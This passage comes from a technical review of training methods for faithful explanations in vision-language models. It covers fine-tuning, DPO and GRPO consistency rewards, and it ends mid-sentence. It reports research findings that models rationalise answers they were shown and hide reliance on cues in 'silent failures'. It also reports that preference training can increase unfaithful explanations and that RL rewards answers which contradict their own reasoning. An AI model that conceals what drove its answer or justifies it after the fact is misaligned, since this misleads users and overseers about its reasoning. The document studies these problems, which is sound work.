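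Liang and colleagues trained each model on both orders together, so the results don't show which order is better for training. They didn't train a model on the answers alone, so the explanations may have contributed little to the gains.

Lee and colleagues did make the second comparison, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images. Qwen scored 74.6% after training on answers alone and 75.1% after training on explanations and answers. Across the four models, the largest gain from adding explanations was 3.6 points, and LLaVA lost 0.4. But when the models trained on answers alone were asked to explain first, balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points, and LLaVA failed to write an explanation in 86.4% of cases. The main benefit of training on explanations was that the models could explain their answers without becoming less accurate.

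### Do answer-shown explanations teach rationalisation?

In most of these datasets, the writer knew the correct answer and may have selected evidence to defend it. A deployed model has no answer key, and if it has learned to defend whatever answer it produces, its explanations will be convincing whether or not the answer is right.

The best evidence for this objection comes from text-only models. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) had one model write reasoning for the same problems, both with the answer hidden and with it shown. The two training sets had the same size, chain length and correctness filter. Models trained on the reasoning written with the answer shown did much worse. Further tests found that the instruction to reason towards the answer caused more of the damage than seeing the answer did. A typical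 symptom was a chain that stated the answer near its beginning.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measures the problem in a teacher, the model that supplies the training examples, by secretly replacing the correct answer in its prompt with a wrong one. On 44 science questions, the teacher adopted the wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points more than expected by chance. The teacher may have reasonably relied on the answer key for some questions it couldn't solve, but its explanations would still have defended the wrong answers.

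Correctness filters don't solve this because, as *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues, reasoning that produced an answer and reasoning added afterwards can look identical and both reach the correct answer. Filtering out visible traces of the answer key also has limits. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) found that pattern matching removed most such traces from a trained model's output, but the net gain was limited because it also lost some correct diagnoses.

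Some training methods deliberately hide that the model was given the answer. *SkillFactory* (2025) gave a text-only model the correct answer as a hint on questions it couldn't otherwise solve, told it never to mention the hint, and discarded any response containing the word "hint". These examples have the same structure as a silent failure, except that the hint is correct, and training rewards the model for reproducing them.

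For vision-language models the evidence is weaker. Ge and colleagues compared two kinds of training explanations, those ReVisE produced while correcting its own mistakes and those the model wrote after seeing the answer. The self-corrected explanations gave better results, but the training sets had only 32 examples. They also found that sentence structure and phrasing mattered a great deal in such small sets, so style may account for the difference.

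Lee and colleagues provide mixed evidence on showing teachers the correct label. Models trained on the resulting explanations became better grounded and more consistent, and were no less accurate than models trained only on answers. Some prompts also asked the teachers for evidence against the label, which a one-sided defence would leave out. Explanations written with the label shown had an average similarity of 91.6% to ones the teachers wrote independently. This is limited evidence that the reasoning was the same, because two texts about the same image and message will be similar even if they weigh the evidence differently.

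However, the trained models' confidence depended less on the evidence they cited. This fits the objection, but this sensitivity also fell in models that Lee and colleagues trained only with rewards for correct answers, so explanations written by teachers who had seen the answer can't be the whole cause. Repeating the experiment with the label hidden from the teachers would help settle the question.

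If the answer is hidden, the writer will fail on the hardest questions, and if the developer discards those failures, the training set will contain mostly easy ones. The text-only results also come from problems where the written steps have to produce the answer, whereas a one-sentence explanation of a photograph may contribute much less to reaching it. A sensible compromise is to hide the answer at first, keep the explanations that reach it, and show the answer only for the remaining questions, without instructing the writer to argue for it.

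Neither choice makes the explanations faithful to the model being trained, because they record how someone else justified the answer. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* reports that Wadhwa and colleagues (2024) found text models can still benefit from training when the explanations are shuffled. Better answers after fine-tuning are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the reasoning in its examples. A planted-cue test is more informative. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' experiments, the models trained without reinforcement learning almost never mentioned relying on a cue.

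## Training on preferences between explanations

Preference training compares several explanations and makes the model more likely to write the better ones, whereas fine-tuning gives it good explanations to imitate. The model often writes the compared explanations itself, so training can target the faults it has. Marking an explanation as good or bad also takes much less time than writing one. The risk is that the model learns whatever sets the preferred explanations apart, which may be their length or polish.

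### Selecting the model's own explanations

Brack, Schramowski and colleagues (2023), in *ILLUME*, built the first full human-feedback loop for explanations about images. It repeats three steps until the explanations stop improving:

1. Sample. The model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and writes up to 25 explanations. It writes five at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words.
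2. Select. A person marks the explanations that fit.
3. Fine-tune. The model trains on the marked explanations, along with about ten times as many ordinary questions and answers.

The loop needs a model that already writes some usable explanations. When asked for reasons on VQA-X, BLIP just repeated the answer 89% of the time and OFA did so 63% of the time, so the researchers used MAGMA, which extends a stronger language model.

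In the benchmark runs, a program instead of a person accepted explanations that scored at least 0.7 on ROUGE-L against a human-written one. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. After eight rounds on VQA-X, the training set held 3,541 of the model's own explanations, and the model reached a CIDEr score of 60.2. Training on the same number of human explanations gave about 57.5, and training on all 29,459 gave 73.8. On ACT-X, a similar collection about people's activities, training on the model's own explanations scored 13 points lower than training on the same number of human ones. These runs don't show that the loop saves labour, because the program needed human explanations to compare against.

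Text overlap was a poor substitute for human judgement. When asked why an animal was a giraffe, the answer "they are standing and eating" scored 0.5 on overlap, while "it has long legs and neck" scored 0.

For the run with real feedback, Brack and colleagues used photographs that people had rated as immoral, 208 for training and 66 for testing. They graded the model's explanations themselves and trained on those they considered excellent or satisfactory. The share of test images with fitting explanations rose from 13.6% to 63.6% after one round and 66.7% after two. The best variant, which retrained the original model on all the explanations accepted so far, reached 77.3%.

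These percentages correspond to 9 and 51 of the 66 images. The paper's chart of the test results uses the best-rated explanation for each image, so 77.3% is probably the share of images for which at least one of several explanations was fitting. A user who saw only one explanation would probably get a fitting one less often.

Every prompt in this run had the form "Is the image content immoral? Yes, because". The prompt supplied the answer, so the model made no decision for its explanation to report. The benchmark runs also supplied the correct answer. The loop trained the model to justify answers it was given, and nothing in the training would stop it from justifying a "yes" about a harmless picture.

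### How direct preference optimisation works

ILLUME trains only on the explanations that people accept. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the ones they reject. For an input x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is:

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))])

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss by a given amount.

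Suppose a person looks at the photograph of the cardiologist and prefers the explanation that cites her badge to one that invents an X-ray. The log-probabilities might be:

| | Preferred: the badge | Rejected: the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | −20 | −18 |
| Model after some training | −17 | −23 |
| Change | +3 | −5 |

Before training, both changes are 0, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After training, the changes differ by 3 − (−5) = 8, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.37.

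The loss depends only on this difference, so changes of −2 and −10 would reduce it just as much. DPO can therefore make the preferred explanation less likely, as long as it reduces the rejected one's probability by a larger factor.

If two responses begin with the same words, those words add the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so the model learns only from what comes after the responses diverge. If the preferred explanation is both more accurate and twice as long, both differences affect training because the loss doesn't separate them.

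### Self-Rationale Calibration

Wu and colleagues, whose filtered explanations appeared in the discussion of fine-tuning, used them to prepare two models for DPO. Their method, Self-Rationale Calibration, has four stages:

1. Explanation-first tuning. Light fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples gets the model to write its explanation before its answer without a special prompt.
2. Candidate search. The model writes several responses to each of about 12,000 questions, and the method keeps up to six that differ most in meaning.
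3. Pairwise scoring. A judge model called R-Scorer compares two candidates at a time, with the correct answer in view, and gives a score from −5 to 5 for how much better one is. It scores every pair in both orders, because the order can affect the result. Each candidate's total combines these scores with the probability the model gave it.
4. Preference training. DPO uses the best candidate as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one.

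The last three stages then repeat with the improved model. The paper presumably contains a mistake, because its ranking formula gives the best candidate the lowest value, while the text says to prefer the highest.

R-Scorer, a small model trained on 21,000 of GPT-4o's scores, takes only text as input, so it has no access to the image. To compensate, a language model writes three questions about the visual details in each explanation. The vision-language model answers them, and R-Scorer reads the answers. This helped somewhat, but the same vision-language model wrote the explanations, so it may confirm its own mistakes. After inventing an X-ray in one explanation, for example, it also had to answer whether the woman in the image was holding one.

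The main results are scores on MMStar, a benchmark of visual perception and reasoning:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Next-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 33.7 | 42.7 |
| Explanation-first tuning only | 34.7 | 42.6 |
| Preference training without explanation-first tuning | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| Full method | 38.9 | 47.6 |

For both models, the full method's gain was larger than the sum of the gains from its two parts. Six other preference methods, designed mostly to make image descriptions more accurate, scored at most 33.7 with LLaVA-1.5.

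These large gains are weak evidence that the method achieves its stated aim of aligning explanations with answers, because MMStar scores only the answers. Wu and colleagues also report that the meaning of repeated responses varied less from round to round, but a model can be stable and still contradict itself. R-Scorer has access to the correct answer, which favors candidates that reach it, so much of the training may simply have rewarded correct answers.

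### Weight of evidence

A more direct approach is to measure how strongly each explanation supports the answer and build the preference pairs from those measurements. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) does this with text-only models that judge whether online reviews are genuine or fake. In one of its examples, a model could cite "a lot of positive language" as a reason for either verdict, so a reader couldn't learn from that explanation why the model chose one over the other.

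Their score is the weight of evidence, which is how much an explanation e raises the log-odds of the model's answer a to a question q:

C(e) = log [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)]

Suppose a model gives "genuine" a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, before it reads the explanation. If the explanation raises the probability to 0.9, the odds become 9 to 1 and the score is log(9/4) = 0.81. If the explanation lowers it to 0.5, the score is log(1/4) = −1.39. Zhao and Daumé call scores below 0 inconsistent and scores above 2 consistent.

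By this standard, 62% to 86% of explanations were inconsistent, depending on the model. An explanation can count as inconsistent without supporting the opposite verdict. If a model is 99% sure of its answer from the review alone and 95% sure after reading the explanation, the score is −1.65, although the model still strongly favours that answer. The researchers had also fine-tuned the models to judge reviews without an explanation in the prompt, so adding one may have made them less certain regardless of its content.

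Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each review, scored them all, and paired explanations from the top 5% or 10% with ones from the bottom. They trained the models on these pairs with DPO and compared their explanations before and after. To estimate faithfulness, they trained a "student" model on 10 or 20 reviews with the original model's answers and explanations, then tested how well the student predicted the original model's answers to new reviews without seeing any explanations.

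| Reviews | Model | Consistency, before → after DPO | Student's F1, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Mistral | −5.6 → −0.5 | 66.2 → 69.8 |
| Hotels | Llama-2 | −3.9 → 2.7 | 58.3 → 63.4 |
| Hotels | Yi-1.5 | 1.3 → 5.1 | 66.0 → 70.9 |
| Products | Mistral | −6.5 → −3.7 | 85.2 → 86.7 |
| Products | Llama-2 | −4.4 → −1.8 | 89.2 → 91.6 |
| Products | Yi-1.5 | −1.7 → 0.1 | 75.5 → 85.2 |

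The paper reports consistency gains of 43.1% to 292.3%. Each percentage is the gain divided by the absolute value of the starting score, so it is large when that score is near zero. The largest, 292.3%, is a gain of 3.8 points by Yi-1.5 on hotel reviews. Llama-2 gained 6.6 points on the same reviews, from a lower starting score. Three of the six average consistency scores were still below zero after training.

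The gains on the faithfulness test were much smaller, at 1.5 to 9.7 points, and may not reflect faithfulness. The original models were right about most reviews, so a student could match most of their answers by learning to recognise fake reviews. An explanation that teaches this skill well would help the student even if the original model had used different evidence.

DPO also changed only the copy of the model that wrote the explanations. The original model still gave the answers, so the training made those answers sound better supported without changing how the model reached them.

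### Separate pairs for answers and explanations

Self-Rationale Calibration ranks the answer and the explanation together, so it is hard to tell which drove the improvement. Tanji and Yamasaki (2025) separated the two in *Iterative Self-Improvement of Vision Language Models for Image Scoring and Self-Explanation*. Their models rate the beauty of a photograph from 0 to 9 and then explain the rating.

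To create training data, the researchers insert a rating into the model's output and let the model continue with an explanation, as if it had chosen that rating itself. They do this with the correct rating, based on the average human score, and again with a wrong one. The resulting texts give two kinds of preference pair:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Rating pairs | Correct rating and the explanation written for it | Wrong rating and the explanation written for it |
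| Explanation pairs | Correct rating and the explanation written for it | Correct rating and the explanation written for the wrong rating |

In an explanation pair, both responses begin with the same rating, so the rating cancels out of the DPO loss and the model learns only from the explanations. Tanji and Yamasaki trained one copy of the model on each kind of pair and merged their weights. The merged model then generated the training data for the next round. The first round used only rating pairs because the original model rated photographs badly.

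GPT-4o scored the agreement between ratings and explanations from 0 to 4. These are the results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B on AVA, a collection of photographs with human ratings:

| Model | Rank correlation with human ratings | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.446 | 3.36 |
| Round 1, rating pairs only | 0.714 | 3.16 |
| Round 2, copy trained on rating pairs | 0.729 | 2.94 |
| Round 2, copy trained on explanation pairs | 0.689 | 3.41 |
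| Round 2, merged | 0.727 | 3.43 |
| Round 4, merged | 0.739 | 3.57 |

Training on rating pairs greatly improved the ratings but made the explanations less consistent with them. Training on explanation pairs reversed this loss, and merging kept most of both gains. Ordinary fine-tuning on ratings alone produced an even higher correlation, 0.768, but consistency fell to 0.68 because the model could no longer write meaningful explanations. Developers who train a model to give better answers should therefore measure consistency again afterwards.

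The final gain in consistency is small, and a model can easily be consistent while giving bad ratings. Before training, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gave every photograph in a second collection a 9 and praised it. After training, its ratings were much better, but its consistency was lower.

GPT-4o received only the rating and explanation, not the photograph, so its score doesn't measure visual grounding. One photograph of a bowl of soup had the lowest possible human rating. Before training, the model praised its "warm and inviting feel" and balanced composition. After training, it rated the photograph 1 and called it basic and uncreative. GPT-4o gave both responses a 3 for consistency. As with ILLUME, the training data came from a model that was given a verdict and generated an explanation to support it, and this model could evidently do so for either verdict.

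The preferred explanations may also contain errors. Lee and colleagues ran automatic tests of grounding and consistency on all the explanations from their larger models, and 22.6% failed at least one test.

### Length, style and personal taste

Most preference pairs differ in more ways than the developer intends. Suppose the preferred response to a question about an image is "There are four planes visible in the image," and the rejected response says there are seven, each leaving a bright white trail. A model can learn to prefer the first response because it is shorter, without counting the planes.

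*VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, measured such differences in four earlier datasets for vision-language models. On average, the two responses in a pair differed in length by 15 to 27 tokens (words or word fragments). Turning one into the other took 30 to 97 word changes. Models trained on one of these datasets, POVID, quickly learned to tell almost every preferred response from its rejected partner, which Wadhawan and colleagues take as a sign that the models were relying on length and style. Pairs can also be too similar. In another dataset, SIMA, 20% of the pairs were duplicates, and the model barely learned to tell the responses apart.

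Their solution is to have GPT-4o create the rejected response by editing the correct, preferred one. GPT-4o changes only the detail that matters, so "four planes" becomes "six planes". In the resulting 30,000 pairs, the two responses differ in length by 3 tokens on average, and turning one into the other takes 6 word changes. Length remains a slight cue, because the rejected response is longer in 79% of pairs, though only by about one token on average.

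DPO on these pairs improved average scores on ten benchmarks by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the scores, so the gains came from the contrast between the responses. The benchmarks mainly test answers and descriptions, so they don't show whether explanations became more faithful. The same editing would work for explanations. For example, "Her badge reads 'cardiologist'" and "Her badge reads 'pharmacist'" differ by only one word, which makes them a good pair for teaching visual grounding.

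The instructions for people choosing between explanations can include style. In *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization*, Zhang, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge the damage shown in social media posts and explain their judgement. Qwen-VL-Max wrote draft explanations, and trained annotators rated each from 1 to 5 on use of evidence, reasoning and how natural the text was. To pass, a draft needed at least 12 points in total and at least 3 on each criterion. Experts rewrote drafts that failed. For 287 of these, the draft became the rejected response and the rewrite became the preferred one.

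A draft with a strongly "AI-like" tone received a 2 for naturalness. A draft with full marks for evidence and reasoning could therefore fail because of its tone, and DPO would then train the model to avoid an explanation whose content was sound.

After DPO, people generally preferred Qwen2.5-VL-7B's explanations to those from the version that had only been fine-tuned, but its answers did not improve. Its accuracy fell from 58.62% to 55.17%, which is one more wrong answer on a test set of 29 posts. There was little reason to expect DPO to improve accuracy, because both responses in each preference pair had the correct damage label.

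The judge model, Qwen-VL-Max, matched the human raters' preferences poorly. It agreed with them on the overall result, including ties, for 59% of the 29 posts. On each of the four criteria, it agreed with them for only 28% to 41% of the posts, about what guessing between a win, a loss and a tie would produce.

Annotators also have distinct habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes a text-only dataset in which one annotator wrote long explanations that referred to the context, while another wrote short verdicts such as "irrelevant". If one person supplies most of the preferences, a model may learn that person's style. Pairs from several annotators, matched for length, would reduce this problem.

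### Influences that annotators cannot see

An annotator with the image, the question and the model's response can check whether the explanation describes the image accurately and supports the answer. But the annotator, like a judge model, cannot see what led the model to its answer. Better instructions or more careful annotators would not help, because that information is missing from the text.

Training on preferences can even discourage honesty. Suppose the user says "I think she's a nurse" and the model answers A because of that remark. One explanation is "You think she is a nurse, so I choose A." Another is "Nurses often work in hospital corridors, so I choose A." Many people would prefer the second because it gives a reason. DPO would then train the model to follow the remark without mentioning it, producing silent failures.

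*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested for this effect in text-only models, using two tasks. In one, a model solved mathematics problems with the solution in the prompt, but was instructed not to use it. In the other, the model chose a pronoun for a person in a sentence that mentioned an occupation, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes. A reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, ranked ten responses to each question, and the best and worst became a preference pair. On the mathematics task, the reward model scored correct responses lower when they admitted using the solution.

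The researchers then removed the solution, or replaced the occupation with a neutral word, and asked again. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue suggested, gave a different answer without the cue, and did not acknowledge it. These are the percentages of unfaithful explanations from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 |
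| DPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| The same, with added admissions | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| DPO with a 27-billion-parameter reward model | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| The same, with added admissions | 23.6 | 12.3 |

DPO with the larger reward model increased unfaithful explanations on both tasks, while the smaller one made little difference. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, to a degree that depends on the preferences. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls this problem "faithfulness bias", in which a reward model scores plausible explanations higher than faithful ones.

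The "added admissions" are Ferreira and colleagues' partial remedy. If removing the cue changes the model's answer from the one the cue suggested, they add a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before the reward model scores it. The reward model can then penalise reliance on the cue whether or not the explanation mentions it. This worked well for pronouns but made only a small difference in mathematics.

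The remedy also requires the developer to know the cue in advance and be able to remove it cleanly. This is easy when the cue is a user's remark but harder when it is a white coat, because the photograph has to be edited. Human annotators could receive the same information, for example a note that the model still answered "doctor" when the badge changed.

A faithfulness metric can also choose the pairs, with no annotator. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes this method for text-only models. The method samples several chains of thought for each question and scores them with the metric. The highest-scoring chain becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. This removes human taste from the pairs, but the model learns whatever the metric rewards, including the metric's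 mistakes. A developer who uses this method should therefore test the result with a different metric.

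## Reinforcement learning and agreement between reasoning and answer

Fine-tuning and DPO usually train a model on texts collected before training starts. Reinforcement learning scores the model's new responses throughout training, so the training signal reflects the model's current habits, including those the reward creates. One such habit is giving the right answer after reasoning that supports a different one.

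### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

GRPO treats the rollouts for one question as a group and converts each one's reward, r, into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four rollouts about the photograph of the cardiologist, and two of them give the correct answer, B. The reward is 1 for B and 0 otherwise, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

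| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her badge reads 'cardiologist', so she is a doctor." | B, doctor | 1 | +1 |
| "She is in a hospital corridor, so she is a nurse." | B, doctor | 1 | +1 |
| "Her badge reads 'cardiologist', so she is a doctor." | A, nurse | 0 | −1 |
| "She is in a hospital corridor, so she is a nurse." | A, nurse | 0 | −1 |

Every word in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so training makes the words of the first two rollouts more likely and the words of the last two less likely. The sentence about the badge appears once in each pair, as does the sentence about the corridor, so the model doesn't learn which reasoning is better, but it does learn to write B after either sentence. The outcome-only reward thus trains the model to pick an answer without using its reasoning.

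The full objective, averaged over all words and rollouts, is:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here ρ is a word's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to move a word's probability far in one update. The KL term is a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training.

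Dividing by the standard deviation has two side effects. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If the rewards are nearly all the same, a small difference can produce a large advantage. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a batch in which 255 responses earn 1 and one earns 0. The response that earns 0 gets an advantage of about −16, so the paper's method discards any advantage above 3 or below −3.

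### Higher accuracy with looser reasoning

Jia and colleagues, whose consistency test the report described earlier, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with outcome-only GRPO on ViRL, a collection of questions about images, using eight rollouts per question. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but reliability-conditioned accuracy, which doesn't count correct answers that contradict their reasoning, only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. The share of correct answers that contradicted their reasoning increased from about 3.5% to 11.6%.

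Most of the decline in consistency came late in training. Reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell until the run ended at step 140. The share of responses with a contradiction rose from 6% to 19% between steps 60 and 140. A developer who tracked only answer accuracy would have had no reason to stop early. A smaller model with three billion parameters started out worse and also became less consistent.

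The inconsistency rate rose from 5.9% to 20.4% on multiple-choice questions and from 1.8% to 14.7% on open-ended ones. Guessing rarely works on open-ended questions, so lucky guesses among a few options cannot fully explain the increase.

The training data made a large difference. In a separate comparison, Jia and colleagues trained one copy of the model on ViRL and another on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems without images. They tested both on the same five image benchmarks:

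| Percentage of responses | Before training | After GSM8K (text only) | After ViRL (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49.1 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Correct and consistent | 47.2 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| Inconsistent | 5.0 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

The model trained on text became more accurate and more consistent, even on images it had not trained on. The training records suggest this happened because GRPO had fewer inconsistent rollouts to reinforce. Among 500 rollouts inspected at each checkpoint, the judge flagged at most 0.4% as inconsistent on GSM8K, but 6.2% to 10.8% on ViRL. Many of the inconsistent ViRL rollouts still earned a reward, so GRPO reinforced them.

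This doesn't show that images cause the problem, because the two datasets also differ in their tasks and in how they check answers. Results also vary between runs: the ViRL model in this comparison ended with 8.2% inconsistent responses, compared with 19% in the main experiment, so the two sets of figures should not be combined. The ViRL run also reached higher accuracy than the run trained on text and, at its best checkpoint, higher reliability-conditioned accuracy.

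### Misleading captions and planted reasoning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found the same drift with different data. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on questions about counting and spatial relations, and in some runs also on geometry problems. Accuracy generally rose during training, while the share of responses whose reasoning matched the answer generally fell. The paper calls this match "faithfulness", but this report calls it consistency. Three judge models gave the same verdict on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than between datasets, so a single run is weak evidence for any method in this area.

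They also tested how easily text could mislead the models. One test put a false caption before the question, and another started the model's chain of thought with a false statement and let the model continue. In some training runs, 40% of the spatial and counting questions came with an added caption or opening line of reasoning. Half of these additions were true and half were false, since a model trained only on false ones could have learned to distrust every caption. This training made the model much more resistant to false captions and somewhat more resistant to false reasoning, but consistency still declined.

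Consistency and resistance to planted falsehoods can conflict. When a model's chain of reasoning opens with a planted falsehood, the best outcome is for the model to correct it in writing. Otherwise, the model must either follow the falsehood to a wrong answer or contradict its own reasoning to give the right one. Among five published models made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, the ones that best kept their accuracy also contradicted their reasoning most. For one of them, SpaceR, the probability it gave the correct option on the original question predicted very well whether its answer would stay correct after the planted reasoning, with a score of 0.945 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). SpaceR's answers apparently came from its first judgement of the image, with little influence from the chain. Vision-R1 scored 0.637 and more often followed the planted reasoning to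 a wrong answer, which is the behaviour that a reward for consistency alone would favour.

A simpler test also suggests that these models' answers depend little on their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues replaced the whole chain with a short remark that contained no reasoning. Accuracy changed by less than 2.3 percentage points in 23 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, and rose by more than five points in the other two.

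The commercial models in the study, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent and harder to mislead. They still made some errors when reconciling text and image, such as calling a cooler a "bucket" to fit a false caption. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from how developers train open models, not from the task itself. The comparison is less direct for planted reasoning, because the researchers could only instruct the commercial models to begin with the false statement.

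Finally, they rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and its reasoning agreed with that answer. This preserved consistency on ordinary training data. When they combined this reward with the added captions and reasoning, the model learned a shortcut. It could earn full reward by following the true captions and true reasoning openings, so it did not learn to tell true from false. A consistency reward needs to be tested with the rest of the training mix.

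### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer likely

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measures consistency without a judge model. It trains a model to choose the next action in first-person videos of everyday tasks. In one example, after ordinary GRPO, the model reasoned that the next step was to move a ball to the golf tee, but answered "hit ball with club". GPT-4.1 rated only 57.9% of the GRPO-trained model's responses as consistent.

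Their method keeps a reference model, which starts as a copy of the model in training and slowly follows it. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of rollouts and keep those whose accuracy reward is at least the group's average. With a reward of 0 or 1, this keeps only the correct ones.
2. Give the reference model the video, the question and a rollout's reasoning. Record p, the average probability it assigns to the words of the rollout's answer. Cap p at 0.95, so that the model gains nothing from pushing it to an extreme.
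3. Average the capped values over the rollouts that were kept, and subtract 0.01. Rollouts at or above this threshold count as consistent.
4. Compute the reward:

R = accuracy + format + 0.5 × accuracy × (1 if consistent, otherwise 0)

Suppose three rollouts are correct and have p values of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.40. After capping, the average is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.74. The first two earn the bonus and the third, whose reasoning supports a different answer, does not.

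The method also drops the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty falls mostly on the reasoning, because the reasoning is much longer than the answer. The answer is then free to change while the reasoning stays close to what the original model would have written. These are the results on three test sets of increasing distance from the training videos, with the consistency rate, all as percentages:

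| Training | Same kitchens | New kitchens | New tasks and places | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus proportional to p | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| Reference model writes its own answer from the reasoning | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| Full method | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

The full method raised consistency by 24.5 points, 12.1 of which came from removing the KL penalty. That change is worth trying first because it requires nothing extra. Consistency was highest when the reference model had to write its own answer from the reasoning, but accuracy on new tasks was then lower than with no consistency reward. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of sampling a new answer each time.

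The reference model receives the video as well as the reasoning, so on an easy question it may give the correct answer a high probability whatever the reasoning contains. Even an empty chain could then receive the bonus, and the results don't rule this out. Comparing p with the probability of the answer without the reasoning, as the weight-of-evidence score does, would help to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the video.

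### Shuffling the options

In multiple-choice questions, a model can copy a letter from its reasoning without using the content. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACRE, a method that detects this. After the model writes its reasoning and answer, ACRE shuffles the options and has the model answer again with the same reasoning already in place. Reasoning such as "Her badge reads 'cardiologist', so she is a doctor" still leads to the right option after the shuffle, but "So the answer is B" may lead the model to choose "pharmacist" if that option is now B.

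ACRE adds the following bonus to the usual reward for a correct answer and proper format:

| First and second answers | Bonus |
|---|---|
| The same, and correct | 1 |
| Different, with one of them correct | 0.9 |
| The same, and wrong | 0.3 |
| Different, and both wrong | 0 |

Huang and colleagues report two consistency rates. The first compares the reasoning with the answer, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The second is the share of responses in which the model gives the same answer after the shuffle. Their starting point was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already been fine-tuned on written chains of thought:

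| Rate and benchmark | Fine-tuned | After GRPO | After ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning agrees with answer, MathVista | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning agrees with answer, MMVU | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Same answer after shuffle, TempCompass | 5.9 | 10.4 | 17.3 |
| Same answer after shuffle, MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Same answer after shuffle, VideoMME | 12.5 | 25.6 | 29.6 |

Ordinary GRPO lowered the first rate and raised the second, so whether a method appears to improve "consistency" can depend entirely on which rate a paper uses. The very low shuffle rates after fine-tuning come largely from chains that end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". These endings lower the score on this test, but the reasoning before the letter may still be sound. ACRE trains directly on the shuffle, so its gains on the second rate partly reflect training on the same task. Its gains on the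 first rate are more informative, but small. People who checked 50 responses from each of two benchmarks found the same pattern, with ACRE ahead of GRPO by four responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

Average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with GRPO on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points higher on two mathematics benchmarks. In a smaller run, training took 5.6 GPU hours instead of 4.5, an increase of 24%. The increase is modest because the model writes only a new answer, not a new reasoning chain.

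### Convincing a listener

A related method gives the reasoning to a separate model. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict which of two AI-generated images people would prefer for a given prompt. The "listener" is a frozen copy of the original model. It receives the images, the prompt and the reasoning without the final answer, and gives a probability p that the correct image is the better one. The reward is:

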